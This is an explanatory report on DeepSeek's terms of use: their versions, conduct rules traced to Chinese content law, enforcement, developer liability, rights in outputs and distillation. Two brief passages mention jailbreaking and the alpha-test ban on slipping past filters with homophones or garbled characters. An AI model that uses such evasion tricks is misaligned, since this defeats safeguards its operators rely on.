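# DeepSeek's terms of use: conduct rules, rights in outputs and governing law

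## The agreements, their versions and who may use the service

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, which generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It offers them through a chatbot and a programming interface. The company became widely known in January 2025, when reports that its R1 model had topped downloads in Apple's App Store unsettled US technology stocks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025).

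Two contracts govern the services that DeepSeek runs itself. The general one is the Terms of Use, which under clause 1.1 of the version dated March 27, 2026 covers websites, apps, software kits for third-party products, and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another (DeepSeek, 2026). The Open Platform Terms of Service (the Open Platform Terms) is an additional contract for developers, meaning people or companies that call DeepSeek's models through the API to build a tool for their own staff or a product for others. Developers must follow both contracts, but as Ropes & Gray pointed out, neither applies to a person who downloads one of DeepSeek's openly released models and runs it locally. In January 2025, a business that wanted the hosted chatbot had to accept the standard terms because DeepSeek offered no enterprise version.

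If the two contracts conflict, the developer contract prevails. The opening paragraph of the March 2026 Terms of Use says that separate terms for a specific function ("Specific Terms") prevail over the general ones, and that all of them together form one agreement. The rule dates back to clause 1.3 of the User Agreement for the chatbot's alpha test, dated October 23, 2023. In the Open Platform Terms of January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) accordingly calls the developer contract a "Specific Agreement" to the Terms of Use.

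The rule matters only where the texts conflict. The general contract applies to anything the developer contract doesn't cover, and the developer contract now covers less. The Open Platform Terms of May 15, 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024) set out account rules (clauses 1.1 to 1.6) and a long list of banned conduct (clauses 3.1 and 3.2) for developers. The January 2025 version replaced most of this with references to the Terms of Use (clauses 2.1 and 3.1), so a developer who reads only the developer contract now misses much of what it requires.

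### Versions, companies and languages

DeepSeek publishes its current English texts in two parallel sets. One uses the company's ordinary name. The other sits in a web folder labelled "en-UK" and calls the service "DSeek"; it includes DeepSeek's *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026). The known English versions are these:

| Date | Document | Company on DeepSeek's side | Standing |
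|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2023 | User Agreement for the alpha test | Beijing and Hangzhou "Fundamental Technology Research" companies, with affiliates | Early text for a test service |
| May 15, 2024 | Terms of Use and Open Platform Terms | Beijing and Hangzhou companies, with affiliates (Open Platform Terms) | Both since replaced |
| By late January 2025 | Terms of Use, revised | Not established | Known from citations by Ropes & Gray |
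| January 20, 2025 | Open Platform Terms, US English | Hangzhou and Beijing companies, with affiliates | Still the US-English text in June 2026 |
| March 27, 2026 | Terms of Use, in the DeepSeek and DSeek editions | Hangzhou company alone | Latest known |
| April 22, 2026, effective April 29 | Open Platform Terms, DSeek edition | Hangzhou company alone | Latest known |

The revised Terms of Use of January 2025 are known only from secondary sources. Ropes & Gray cited clause 4.2 for the ownership of outputs and clause 9.1 for the governing law, and those numbers do not fit the May 2024 text. The firm's citations to sections 3 and 4 match the March 2026 text, but the sections it cited as 7 and 9 are now 8 and 10. The indemnity, for instance, has moved from clause 7.5 to clause 8.5. DeepSeek therefore seems to have since inserted a section after section 4, most likely the present section 5,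 on AI-generated content. The revision may have come out on January 20, 2025, together with the Open Platform Terms, but no copy confirms the date.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five AI companies as they stood in November 2025 and found that only DeepSeek's had no special requirements for high-stakes uses. The researchers saw no changes by January 2026. Clause 5.4 of the March 2026 Terms of Use, however, requires human review of outputs that feed into important decisions about people. If the researchers read the earlier text correctly, at least that clause of the section was new in the March revision.

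The two English sets of developer terms now differ. In a copy stored in June 2026, the US-English Open Platform Terms are still dated January 20, 2025, more than a month after the April text took effect in the DSeek edition. The April text updates names and also makes other changes, including new rules against developers passing themselves off as DeepSeek's official partners (clauses 5.3 and 5.4) and a new section on AI-generated content (section 8). The folder label suggests that DeepSeek means the DSeek edition for British readers, but the developer contract doesn't specify a territory, and neither text has a clause that determines which one applies to a developer elsewhere.

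The opening lines of the *DSeek Terms of Use* and its developer counterpart use "DSeek" as shorthand for Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., the company behind the ordinary edition of the Terms of Use, but give no reason for the name. The April 2026 text also uses "DSeek" in the trade mark clause as the example of a brand that developers may not use without permission, where the US-English Open Platform Terms give "DeepSeek" (clause 5.2, January 2025).

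DeepSeek has changed the companies named in its terms more than once. For the alpha test, it named two firms, in Beijing and Hangzhou, each with "Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Technology Research" in its title. By May 2024 the English names had become shorter, Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and its Hangzhou namesake. These could well be new translations of the same Chinese names, but DeepSeek does not explain the change. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company moved to first place, and in the 2026 texts it is the only company named. For developers, the US-English contract lists two named companies and their unnamed affiliates as the platform's joint owners and operators, while the DSeek edition lists only one company. The difference might matter to a developer with a claim for money, even though under both versions disputes go to the courts at the Hangzhou company's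 registered office.

DeepSeek has issued a Chinese edition of the Open Platform Terms (开放平台), which its Chinese API documentation links to. The date and wording of that edition remain unconfirmed, as do those of the current Chinese user agreement (用户协议) for the general service. The English March 2026 Terms of Use and both English editions of the Open Platform Terms have no clause on which language prevails if the Chinese and English wordings differ, though the Chinese contracts may have one.

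The alpha-test User Agreement is not evidence of what DeepSeek's Chinese users agree to today. Its English reads like a translation, since clause 3.7(5) calls the company "Depth Seeker", a literal rendering of its Chinese name, 深度求索. But the original would be, at most, a Chinese draft from 2023, written for a test service.

### Accepting the terms and opening an account

Under the March 2026 Terms of Use, a user accepts by clicking on a web page or ticking a box, and this acceptance covers every related set of rules. For developers, the opening section of the Open Platform Terms also counts "actually using our Services" as agreement, in both the January 2025 and April 2026 versions. DeepSeek applied the same rule to users of the alpha test. Anyone who objects to any part of the Terms of Use, or who "cannot accurately understand our interpretation of any term", must click disagree or stop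 using the service.

During the alpha test, a person had to apply for access, obtain DeepSeek's permission and register "in real name" (clause 2.2, October 2023). DeepSeek dropped the real-name wording from the later English contracts. The May 2024 Open Platform Terms let developers sign up with an email address or a Google account (clause 1.2), and the March 2026 Terms of Use allow an email address or any third-party account that the sign-up page supports (clause 2.2). Users must still give accurate and truthful information. If DeepSeek suspects they haven't, it may withhold functions. Since at least March 2026, it has also promised to let the user explain or object, and to restore access promptly if it accepts the explanation, which it decides at its "sole discretion". The May 2024 developer terms did not include this chance to respond.

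Two other account rules have softened. In the alpha test, DeepSeek reviewed and approved users' requests to close their accounts (clause 2.7) and took no responsibility for losses from a leaked password (clause 2.6). Under the March 2026 Terms of Use, users can delete their accounts (clause 2.5), and they bear the losses from a leak unless DeepSeek caused those losses intentionally or through gross negligence (clause 2.4). Users still may not transfer an account, give it away or leave it to heirs.

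Under clause 2.1 of both the January 2025 and the April 2026 Open Platform Terms, developers use the same account as for the chatbot. They also create an API key, a secret string that identifies their software to DeepSeek's servers. Under clause 2.2, the developer alone bears the consequences if a key is shared or leaked. The general terms make an exception for passwords when DeepSeek is at fault, but clause 2.2 has no such exception for keys. Because the Open Platform Terms prevail over the general terms in a conflict, a developer could not safely rely on the password exception.

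### Age limits

DeepSeek describes its services as "primarily intended for adults" in clause 2.1 of the March 2026 Terms of Use. A user who is "under 18 years old or the minimum age required in your country" must read the terms with a legal guardian and may use the services only with the guardian's consent. The alpha-test agreement and the May 2024 developer text had the same requirements, but the age threshold was simply 18. The alpha-test agreement also made guardians responsible for keeping minors from "over-dependence or indulgence" (clause 2.1).

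The reference to national law makes the current rule less clear than the old one. A 17-year-old in a country that sets the minimum age at 16 needs consent if both thresholds apply, but not if the national age replaces 18. DeepSeek also doesn't specify whether the national age means the minimum for using a chatbot, making a contract or agreeing to the processing of personal data. Davidson and colleagues, who found the same wording in the November 2025 terms, called it vague and contrasted it with the rule at Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, which treats everyone under 18 as a minor wherever they live. The opening section of the developer contract refers only to minors under 18, even in the April 2026 version, so young developers have more reason than other young users to assume that the threshold is 18.

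On either reading, clause 2.1 sets no minimum age, so a ten-year-old with a guardian's consent would satisfy it. DeepSeek also does not ask for proof of age in clause 2.2, which explains how to register.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists a different minimum age. Its guide for parents and other users, *DeepSeek* (2025), last updated on March 7, 2025, gives the age as "14+" "according to DeepSeek" but cites no document for the number. The guide links to DeepSeek's terms of use and privacy policy. The figure may come from the new privacy policy (2025) that DeepSeek issued on February 14, but this is unconfirmed. It could also have appeared in the lost January 2025 revision of the Terms of Use. That seems less likely, because the developer contract of the same month refers to minors under 18, as do the surviving texts from before and after.

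Under the March 2026 Terms of Use, a 15-year-old would need a guardian's consent to use the chatbot, unless the national minimum age is 15 or lower and replaces the threshold of 18. A parent could read the "14+" figure as permission for a 15-year-old to use it alone.

### How DeepSeek changes the terms

DeepSeek may revise the Terms of Use from time to time. Under clause 11.1 of the March 2026 version, the new text replaces the old "once announced". Users who reject a change must stop using the service immediately, and continued use counts as acceptance. The clause includes no waiting period or promise of individual notice, and refers users to the official website for the latest version. By contrast, DeepSeek promises in clause 1.3 to notify users promptly of changes to the service itself that may greatly affect their rights, through a message on the site, a website announcement or an email.

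Two earlier agreements were blunter, stating that users who accepted the terms also accepted any later modification (clause 9.1 of the alpha-test agreement and clause 12.1 of the May 2024 Open Platform Terms). By January 2025, DeepSeek had replaced that sentence in the developer contract with a list of reasons for revising the terms, such as changes in law, technology or the product (clause 10.1). The list ends with "other requirements", so it limits DeepSeek very little.

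Only the April 2026 developer terms provide for a delay before changes take effect. Clause 11.1 sets it at seven days after release, and DeepSeek followed the same timetable for the terms themselves, releasing them on April 22 and bringing them into force on April 29. A week gives developers some time to read the new terms and, if necessary, move a product to another supplier. But the delay applies only to changes to the Open Platform Terms. Developers in the DSeek edition take most of their conduct rules from the *DSeek Terms of Use*, through clause 3.1, and must ensure that their own customers follow them too. If DeepSeek used the procedure in the general terms to revise those rules, it could change them on the day of the announcement.

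## What users may not do, and how DeepSeek enforces it

DeepSeek's first English conduct rules followed Chinese content law closely. In clause 3.4 of the alpha-test User Agreement (October 2023), DeepSeek told users not to enter anything that would lead the model to produce illegal output, and listed twelve kinds. The first is opposing the principles of China's constitution. Others include subverting state power, "denying the deeds of martyrdom" and inciting unlawful demonstrations. By May 2024 the English terms had a very different list of ten categories covering, for example, hateful, sexual and criminal content.

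### The twelve categories and their sources

Most of the twelve match Article 6 of the *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), issued by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Article 6 resembles a shorter list in Article 15 of an older regulation on internet services, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, hosts in English. A few phrases, including the ban on overthrowing the socialist system, are closer to Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023, ten weeks before the date of the alpha-test agreement.

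Chinese law also gave DeepSeek a reason to put such rules in a contract. Article 9 of the Interim Measures requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users, and Article 14 requires them to act against users' illegal activities "in accordance with laws and agreements". Article 18 of the 2019 Provisions forbids users to release anything on the Article 6 list. The alpha-test clause was broader because it applied to what a person typed in a private chat, even if nobody published the answer.

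The table sets the twelve categories beside the nearest rules in the March 2026 Terms of Use.

| Alpha-test agreement, clause 3.4 | Match in Chinese rules | Nearest English rule, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opposing constitutional principles | 2019 Provisions, Art. 6(1) | None by name |
| 2. Endangering national security, subverting state power, overthrowing the socialist system | Art. 6(2); Interim Measures, Art. 4(1) | None by name |
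| 3. Damaging the state's honor and interests | Art. 6(3) | None by name |
| 4. Inciting ethnic hatred | Art. 6(6) | Hateful or discriminatory content, 3.4(1) and (4) |
| 5. Denying martyrs' deeds, whitewashing wars of aggression | Art. 6(4), for martyrs only | None by name |
| 6. Undermining religious policy, promoting cults and superstition | Art. 6(7) | None by name |
| 7. Spreading rumors and false information | Art. 6(8); Interim Measures, Art. 4(1) | False information, 5.3 |
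| 8. Promoting obscenity, gambling, violence, terrorism or crime | Art. 6(5) and (9) | Sexual, violent and criminal content, 3.4(5), (6) and (9) |
| 9. Inciting unlawful assemblies and demonstrations | None in these rules | None by name |
| 10. Slander, breaches of privacy and other rights | Art. 6(10) | Defamation, 3.4(1); others' rights, 3.2 and 3.6 |
| 11. Undermining international relations and peace | None in these rules | None by name |
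| 12. Anything else that laws or regulations prohibit | Art. 6(11) | Unlawful use, 3.2 and 3.6 |

Clause 3.5 of the alpha-test agreement also banned prompts that produce "unfriendly" dialogue, such as curses, threats and prejudice against particular groups. Clause 3.6 banned attempts to get around DeepSeek's filters with garbled characters or with "variants, harmonies and other ways". "Harmonies" is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese word for homophones, which let a user replace a blocked word with one that sounds the same.

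Without the wording of the current Chinese user agreement, it is unclear whether users in China still face the twelve categories. The Chinese and English terms can differ, as they do in the developer contracts. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* (2025), by Li and Xu of the Chinese law firm Guantao, describes a Chinese edition that names China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law when it sets out developers' duties. Clause 3.3 of the January 2025 English text refers only to "any applicable laws and regulations" (DeepSeek).

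### The ten English categories

Clause 3.4 of the March 2026 Terms of Use applies to any "content or a chatbot" that a user generates, expresses or promotes with the service. DeepSeek bans material that:

1. is hateful, defamatory, offensive, abusive or vulgar;
2. sets out to provoke, bully or troll someone;
3. may harass, threaten, scare, embarrass or upset another person;
4. discriminates, for example by race, gender, religion or age;
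5. is pornographic or sexually explicit, including sexual chatbots;
6. promotes or glorifies violence, terrorism or extremism;
7. exploits or harms minors, or exposes them to such content;
8. appeals specifically to minors or takes on the persona of one;
9. encourages a crime or gives instructions for it;
10. impersonates a real person without consent or a label such as "parody".

Some of these categories are very broad. A layoff letter "may upset" its reader, and so may a ghost story or a frank medical explanation. The clause has no exception for fiction, journalism or teaching. Read literally, it bans much ordinary writing, so users depend on DeepSeek to apply it sensibly. The *DSeek Terms of Use* have the same ten categories (DeepSeek).

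Several Chinese rules remain elsewhere in the English terms. Clause 3.6(3) forbids using "algorithms, data, platforms, etc." for monopoly or unfair competition, which closely follows Article 4(3) of the Interim Measures. Clause 3.3 lets DeepSeek build "databases for illegal content features", a phrase from the alpha-test agreement. More important for users, clauses 3.2 and 3.6 prohibit any use that violates "laws and regulations", without specifying whose.

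Clause 3.4, which appears only in the developer contracts, requires developers to take measures against risks "such as data security, public opinion, or misuse". Both the January 2025 text (DeepSeek) and the April 2026 text (DeepSeek) include this wording, but neither explains what a public opinion risk is. The phrase resembles Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires a security assessment for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to Li and Xu, such services include forums, chat rooms and other channels through which the public can express opinions or be moved to act.

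The April 2026 developer terms also forbid associating DeepSeek's brand with "politically sensitive" content, and again do not define the term (clause 5.3(4)). This rule restricts only the use of the brand. A news site could let readers question an unbranded chatbot about an election without breaching it, but might breach it by advertising the same chatbot as a DeepSeek product.

### Does a political question breach the terms?

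Suppose a user in Canada asks the chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, then asks for an essay in favor of Taiwan's independence. Neither request falls into the ten categories unless its wording is, for example, hateful or offensive. Whether the terms allow these requests therefore depends on the general ban on unlawful use.

There is a case for finding a breach. Mainland Chinese law governs DeepSeek's contracts, as clause 10.1 of the April 2026 Open Platform Terms provides for developers. A Chinese court could therefore read "laws and regulations" as Chinese ones, especially since clause 3.6(5) of the March 2026 Terms of Use also refers to "administrative regulations", a standard term in Chinese legislation. The 2019 Provisions prohibit content that damages national unity, and an essay supporting Taiwan's independence could easily count as such content. The argument is stronger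 because DeepSeek is based in China and the Provisions cover the governance of online content there.

But a choice of law determines how a court interprets a contract. It does not by itself extend China's public rules to a person in Canada. Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 18 of the 2019 Provisions prohibits users from releasing banned content, not from asking about it. DeepSeek had also included the political bans in an English contract in 2023, but it left them out of the later list. In clause 4.1 of the Terms of Use, users promise only that their inputs and outputs will not violate laws "applicable to those Inputs and Outputs".

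The second reading is stronger, particularly for the question about 1989, where the user is asking for information and not advocating anything. The essay is harder to judge if the user publishes it on a Chinese platform, where the Chinese rules could apply directly.

A user who wins that argument may still lose the account, because clause 8.2 of the March 2026 Terms of Use lets DeepSeek "independently judge" users and act against any use that "could cause risk or harm to DeepSeek", whether or not it breaches the terms. For example, a politically sensitive conversation could create a regulatory risk for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, even if it breaks no rule.

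### Security testing, scraping and dangerous uses

Clause 3.5 of the March 2026 Terms of Use forbids users to "probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities" in the software or network without permission. The clause makes no exception for researchers who look for flaws in good faith and report them privately. It is less clear whether the rule covers "jailbreaking" (writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), because the ban on testing refers to software and networks, but the opening of the clause also forbids attacks on "models". Either way, a tester who obtains instructions for a crime would risk breaching clause 3.4(9). These limits don't apply to openly released models that researchers run locally.

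The same clause prohibits reverse engineering and any attempt to discover the service's source code, models or algorithms. It also prohibits "capturing, copying any content of the Services", including with robots and spiders, which are programs that collect web pages automatically. This ban is probably aimed at bulk collection of material from DeepSeek's site. Read literally, it would also stop a user from copying an answer into a document, but that can't be the intention, because clause 4.2 gives users broad permission to use outputs, including for training other models. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, noted that DeepSeek bans robots and spiders in its terms but does not disclose its own crawling practices.

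DeepSeek has dropped some limits on commercial use. The alpha-test agreement gave users only a "non-commercial" right to use the service (clause 3.1) and banned developing competing products (clause 3.7(3)). The March 2026 grant has no such limit, though users still need permission to resell, rent or sublicense the service itself (clause 3.6(4)).

DeepSeek has also made its rule on dangerous uses more general. The May 2024 terms named weapons and critical infrastructure. Clause 3.6(2) of the March 2026 text instead prohibits purposes that may seriously harm "physical health, psychology, society, or the economy", or that violate "scientific and technological ethics". The new wording almost certainly still covers weapons development. Infrastructure work is harder to classify, because software that helps schedule repairs at a power station is not obviously dangerous. An engineer could check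 such a project against the old list, but now has to guess how DeepSeek would assess the risk.

Developers must also obey export controls and sanctions. They may not provide the service to countries under comprehensive sanctions or to parties on restricted lists. They are also responsible for their end users' compliance (section 8 of the January 2025 Open Platform Terms, DeepSeek).

### Labelling AI-generated text

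Under clause 3.1 of the March 2026 Terms of Use, anyone who publishes or shares DeepSeek's output must check its accuracy and "clearly indicate" that AI generated it. Clause 5.3 prohibits users from deleting, altering, forging or concealing the labels DeepSeek places on content within its platform.

These duties closely resemble those in the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Four agencies announced the measures on March 14, 2025, along with a mandatory national standard on labelling methods, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures provide for visible labels, such as a notice beside a chatbot's answer, and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Article 10 requires people who post AI-generated content on online platforms to declare it and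 use the platform's labelling tools.

The 2025 measures can't be the original source of DeepSeek's rule, however, because clause 3.1 of the alpha-test agreement required users to mark published output "conspicuously" some seventeen months before the announcement. By then, Article 12 of the Interim Measures required providers to label generated content under earlier rules on synthetic media.

The contract is stricter than the labelling measures in one respect. Article 10 of the measures prohibits "maliciously" removing or altering a label, but DeepSeek's clause 5.3 has no such qualification. Article 9 allows a provider to supply content without visible labels at a user's request, if the service agreement explains the user's duties and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. DeepSeek's English labelling clauses do not offer this option.

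A user outside China who posts a product description written by DeepSeek must therefore label it, even if local law doesn't require this. The terms set no minimum length and don't specify how much human editing would end the duty. Clause 8.1 of the April 2026 terms also requires developers in the DSeek edition to tell end users that outputs come from AI and may contain errors (DeepSeek).

### From filtering to a report to the authorities

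DeepSeek's enforcement begins with monitoring users. The alpha-test agreement allowed it to review their behavior, including their inputs and outputs, "technically or manually" (clause 3.3), and the May 2024 terms still provided for manual review. Li and Xu describe a matching Chinese rule on synthetic media, which requires providers to review users' input and the resulting content by technical or manual means.

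Clause 3.3 of the March 2026 Terms of Use mentions only "technical means", such as risk filters, and no longer refers to inputs and outputs by name. Its list of methods is open-ended and does not rule out manual review, so employees could still read conversations. Other people can also report a suspected violation through the "Contact Us" button or by email (section 7).

Clause 8.2 lets DeepSeek issue a warning, set a deadline for correction, restrict functions, suspend or close the account, ban the person from registering again, and delete content. DeepSeek need not start with the mildest measure, so a first offense could lead directly to closure. The alpha-test agreement allowed sanctions "without notice" (clause 3.9). The March 2026 clause no longer has those words, but it doesn't require DeepSeek to give a warning.

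If DeepSeek suspects illegal conduct, it will also keep the relevant records, report the matter to "the competent authorities in accordance with the law" and cooperate with their investigation. Article 14 of the Interim Measures imposes the same duties to keep records and report, and Article 16 of the older internet regulation hosted by WIPO contains a similar duty for illegal content on a provider's website. The English terms do not specify which country's authorities would receive a report about a foreign user. DeepSeek operates from Hangzhou, so it would most likely report to Chinese authorities, but the wording would also permit a report elsewhere.

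A user who thinks DeepSeek has made a mistake has little recourse. Clause 2.2 lets users explain or object when their registration information is faulty, but clause 8.2 has no equivalent for conduct. A suspended user can write to DeepSeek through the complaints channel, but section 7 sets no deadline for an answer. Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to publish their complaints procedure and response times, but only for services those measures cover.

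The user must also compensate DeepSeek for losses from a violation, including legal fees and fines. Under the March 2026 text, the two sides share liability according to fault if DeepSeek is also to blame.

### Developers' responsibility for their end users

DeepSeek describes its API as a "neutral, basic" technology service and makes developers responsible for whatever they build on it (clause 3.2 of the Open Platform Terms, January 2025 and April 2026). Developers must make agreements with their end users and "regulate and manage" how those people use the product.

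A case that Li and Xu discuss shows why this division of responsibility matters. An operator had built an AI image platform on an open-source model, and its users generated pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the operator had not infringed the copyright directly, because it took no part in users' uploading and sharing, but was liable for assisting the infringement because it had failed to take reasonable care. The case did not involve DeepSeek's terms, but a developer who builds on DeepSeek's API could face a similar claim.

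Developers who serve the public in mainland China may also have to meet regulatory requirements. In Li and Xu's view, a public-facing product that calls an already approved model through an API needs only registration, which is simpler than full filing, and a purely internal tool currently needs neither. Regulators enforce these kinds of requirements. In the first half of 2024, authorities in Chongqing ordered several operators to stop offering generative AI services that had not passed a security assessment, including one that provided access to ChatGPT.

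The April 2026 terms put more of the risk on developers. Under clause 7.1, developers must guarantee that their end users will act in good faith, obey applicable law and respect other people's rights. If an end user doesn't, the developer is "jointly and severally liable" for DeepSeek's resulting losses. This means DeepSeek can demand the full amount from the developer, who would then have to recover the end user's share. That may be impossible in practice for a small company with thousands of anonymous users.

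DeepSeek has also lowered the threshold for sanctions. The January 2025 terms allowed them in response to the developer's own "violation" (clause 7.1, DeepSeek). Clause 7.2 of the April 2026 terms allows them if DeepSeek believes a developer or an end user "may be in breach". DeepSeek can then suspend the developer's account without prior notice, so one person's conduct could disable the product for every customer. As before, DeepSeek may also announce the sanction publicly.

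Under clause 5.4 of the April 2026 terms, misuse of DeepSeek's brand is a fundamental breach even if it causes no damage. DeepSeek may then end the contract, keep the developer's unspent balance and require a public statement that it and the developer have no special relationship. Without such a breach, a developer can apply for a refund of the unspent balance, less handling fees (clause 6.3).

The penalty may apply more widely than DeepSeek intended. The required public statement suggests that DeepSeek had false claims of partnership in mind, but the penalty covers a breach of "any provision of this Section", and section 5 also requires developers to show end users a privacy policy (clause 5.5). On a literal reading, a developer who forgot to publish one could lose a prepaid balance. Neither this penalty nor the joint liability for end users appears in the US-English Open Platform Terms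 of January 2025.

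## Who holds the rights in inputs and outputs

In 2023, DeepSeek's terms kept the rights in the model's answers for the company and banned users from building competing products with the service. DeepSeek now transfers its rights in the answers to users and lets them use the answers to train other models.

| Document | Rights in outputs | DeepSeek's use of inputs and outputs | Competing products and distillation |
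|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-test agreement, October 2023 | Reserved to DeepSeek, with exceptions (4.1, 4.2) | Perpetual licence over users' content (4.4) | Ban on competing products (3.7(3)) |
| Open Platform Terms, May 2024 | No assignment to developers | Perpetual licence over both (4.3); de-identified use to improve services (5.4) | Ban on competing products (3.1(11)) |
| Open Platform Terms, January 2025 | Assignment to developers (4.2) | No clause | Permission to distill (4.2) |
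| Terms of Use, March 2026 | Assignment to users (4.2) | De-identified use, with an opt-out (4.3) | Permission to distill (4.2) |
| Open Platform Terms, DSeek edition, April 2026 | Assignment "subject to your compliance" (4.2) | No clause | Permission to distill (4.2) |

### How DeepSeek gave up its claim to outputs

In clause 4.1 of the alpha-test agreement, DeepSeek claimed all the rights the law allowed in the service's "data, information, outputs", except those it gave to someone else. Under clause 4.4, users also granted DeepSeek and its affiliates a permanent, free, worldwide licence to edit, publish, translate and commercially use anything they uploaded or transmitted, and to license it to others.

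By May 2024, DeepSeek had confirmed that developers keep their rights in what they submit (clause 4.2), but it did not assign them the outputs. The new licence to DeepSeek was still perpetual and irrevocable and now covered outputs too, though only "in connection with the provision of the Services" (clause 4.3). It was unclear who owned the outputs. Clause 4.1 reserved DeepSeek's rights in the text it provides on the platform and banned anyone from copying or displaying that text without permission. If the text included outputs, developers would have needed permission to show an answer to their own customers, which would have defeated the purpose of the API. DeepSeek would also hardly have needed a licence over outputs it already owned.

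On January 20, 2025, the date of the new Open Platform Terms, DeepSeek released its R1 model and announced that "API outputs can now be used for fine-tuning & distillation". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often so that a small, cheap model learns to imitate a large one. On the same day, DeepSeek released six small models it had distilled from R1.

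Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* includes an English text of DeepSeek's longer announcement, in which DeepSeek says it had updated the user agreement for its "online product" to explicitly allow distillation. This makes January 20 a more likely date for the lost revision of the general Terms of Use. The announcement gives prices in yuan and links to Chinese documentation, so it is probably a translation, and the Chinese agreement probably gained a similar permission, though its exact wording is unconfirmed.

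The old licences may not have ended. New versions of the terms replace earlier ones, but a licence that DeepSeek called perpetual and irrevocable might still cover material that developers submitted in 2024. The January 2025 text has no transitional rule on this.

In April 2026, DeepSeek changed its terms in a way that makes developers' rights in inputs and outputs look less secure. The earlier text grants these rights "subject to applicable law and our Terms", while the new one makes them "subject to your compliance" with both. A developer who breaks a rule, for example by not telling customers that AI wrote an answer, probably still acquires the rights in the outputs, though DeepSeek could argue otherwise. The same condition applies to the developer's rights in its own inputs, and DeepSeek can hardly have meant that a company loses the rights in its own documents by leaving out a notice.

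Clause 5.1 of both developer texts provides that neither side's rights "will be transferred to the other" through performance of the contract, which, read alone, contradicts the assignment of outputs. But the sentence before it concerns intellectual property that each side held before using the service, so the clause most likely protects things like DeepSeek's models and the developer's existing software, and leaves outputs to clause 4.2.

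### What "if any" means

DeepSeek assigns users "any rights, title, and interests—if any—in the Outputs" (clause 4.2, March 2026). The words "if any" matter because a contract can transfer only rights that exist, and copyright law determines whether anyone owns machine-written text. If nobody does, the assignment gives the user no right to stop a competitor from copying the text. It does still prevent DeepSeek from later claiming the text as its own.

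In China, who holds the rights in an output depends on what the person contributed. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, as saying that the same test applies to AI-generated and traditional works: the content must be original and come from a natural person's intellectual effort. Under that test, a user who types "write a product description" would have a weaker claim than someone who plans the structure and reworks the text through several drafts.

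US law also requires a human contribution. According to Winston & Strawn's March 2025 article *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, a prompt alone does not make an output copyrightable. But people can hold copyright in their own work if it remains perceptible in the output, or in the way they modify or arrange the output. A business that may need to enforce its rights therefore has good reason to keep drafts that show its own edits.

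An output can also contain material that belongs to somebody else. A provider can't assign the rights in that material to a user, because it never held them. Xinmin Weekly describes what it calls China's first case over infringing material from a large AI model. The Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI platform had failed to take reasonable care to prevent infringing images, and ordered it to take technical measures against them and pay 10,000 yuan. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), the test for infringement is "substantial similarity". Copyright does not protect a style, but an output may infringe if it closely matches a work's original expression, structure or core elements.

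In clause 4.2 of the Terms of Use, DeepSeek warns that outputs may not be unique and excludes other users' outputs from its assignment of rights. Without this exclusion, if two café owners asked for a slogan and received the same one, DeepSeek would be assigning all rights in it to both. As the terms stand, neither owner can rely on the contract to stop the other from using the slogan. The developer texts don't include this provision, but it doesn't conflict with them, so it should apply to API users as well.

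### Training a small model on API outputs

Clause 4.2 of DeepSeek's January 2025 Open Platform Terms lets developers use outputs for "derivative product development" and for "training other models (such as model distillation)". This covers a company that sends 100,000 customer questions to DeepSeek's API, stores the answers and uses them to train a small model, which it then sells. But the permission is subject to the rest of the terms, and the general contract's rules on copying and unfair competition could seem to prohibit such a project.

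Read literally, the ban on automated copying in clause 3.5(3) of the March 2026 Terms of Use covers a script that saves 100,000 answers. But an API exists so that software can request and use answers automatically, and the ban would make the permission to distill useless, because nobody can distill a model without collecting its outputs in bulk. DeepSeek also excludes inputs and outputs from the intellectual property it claims in the service (clause 6.1).

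The precedence rule also supports the company, because the developer contract prevails over the general terms when the two conflict. DeepSeek could reply that they do not conflict, since the permission is "subject to" all its terms, including the ban on copying. But that reading would leave the permission with almost no effect, so a court would have good reason to reject it.

The company's position would be weaker if it used a bot to collect answers from the chatbot's website. It would then have to rely on the general permission to distill, which covers only legal use that follows the Terms of Use. Collecting conversations that other people have shared through public links would be riskier still. DeepSeek has not assigned those outputs to the company, and under clause 1.6 it uses the robots exclusion protocol, a standard way of asking crawlers to stay out, to discourage scraping them.

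Clause 3.6(3), on unfair competition, does not necessarily rule out selling a rival model, because competing is not unfair in itself. In May 2024, DeepSeek's terms separately banned unfair competition (clause 3.1(8)) and competing products (clause 3.1(11)). DeepSeek later dropped that second ban, a change that would have achieved little if the rule on unfair competition already covered competing products.

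Chinese competition law supports the same conclusion. Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, prohibits obtaining and using other people's lawful data by improper means, such as bypassing technical protections. Han Kun adds that unauthorized mass scraping of a public platform may be unfair if it substantially replaces the platform's service or exploits its data in bad faith. Although the small model may well replace DeepSeek's API for some customers, the company paid for its answers and had permission to train on them. It would have a much weaker defense if it had used stolen API keys or evaded technical limits.

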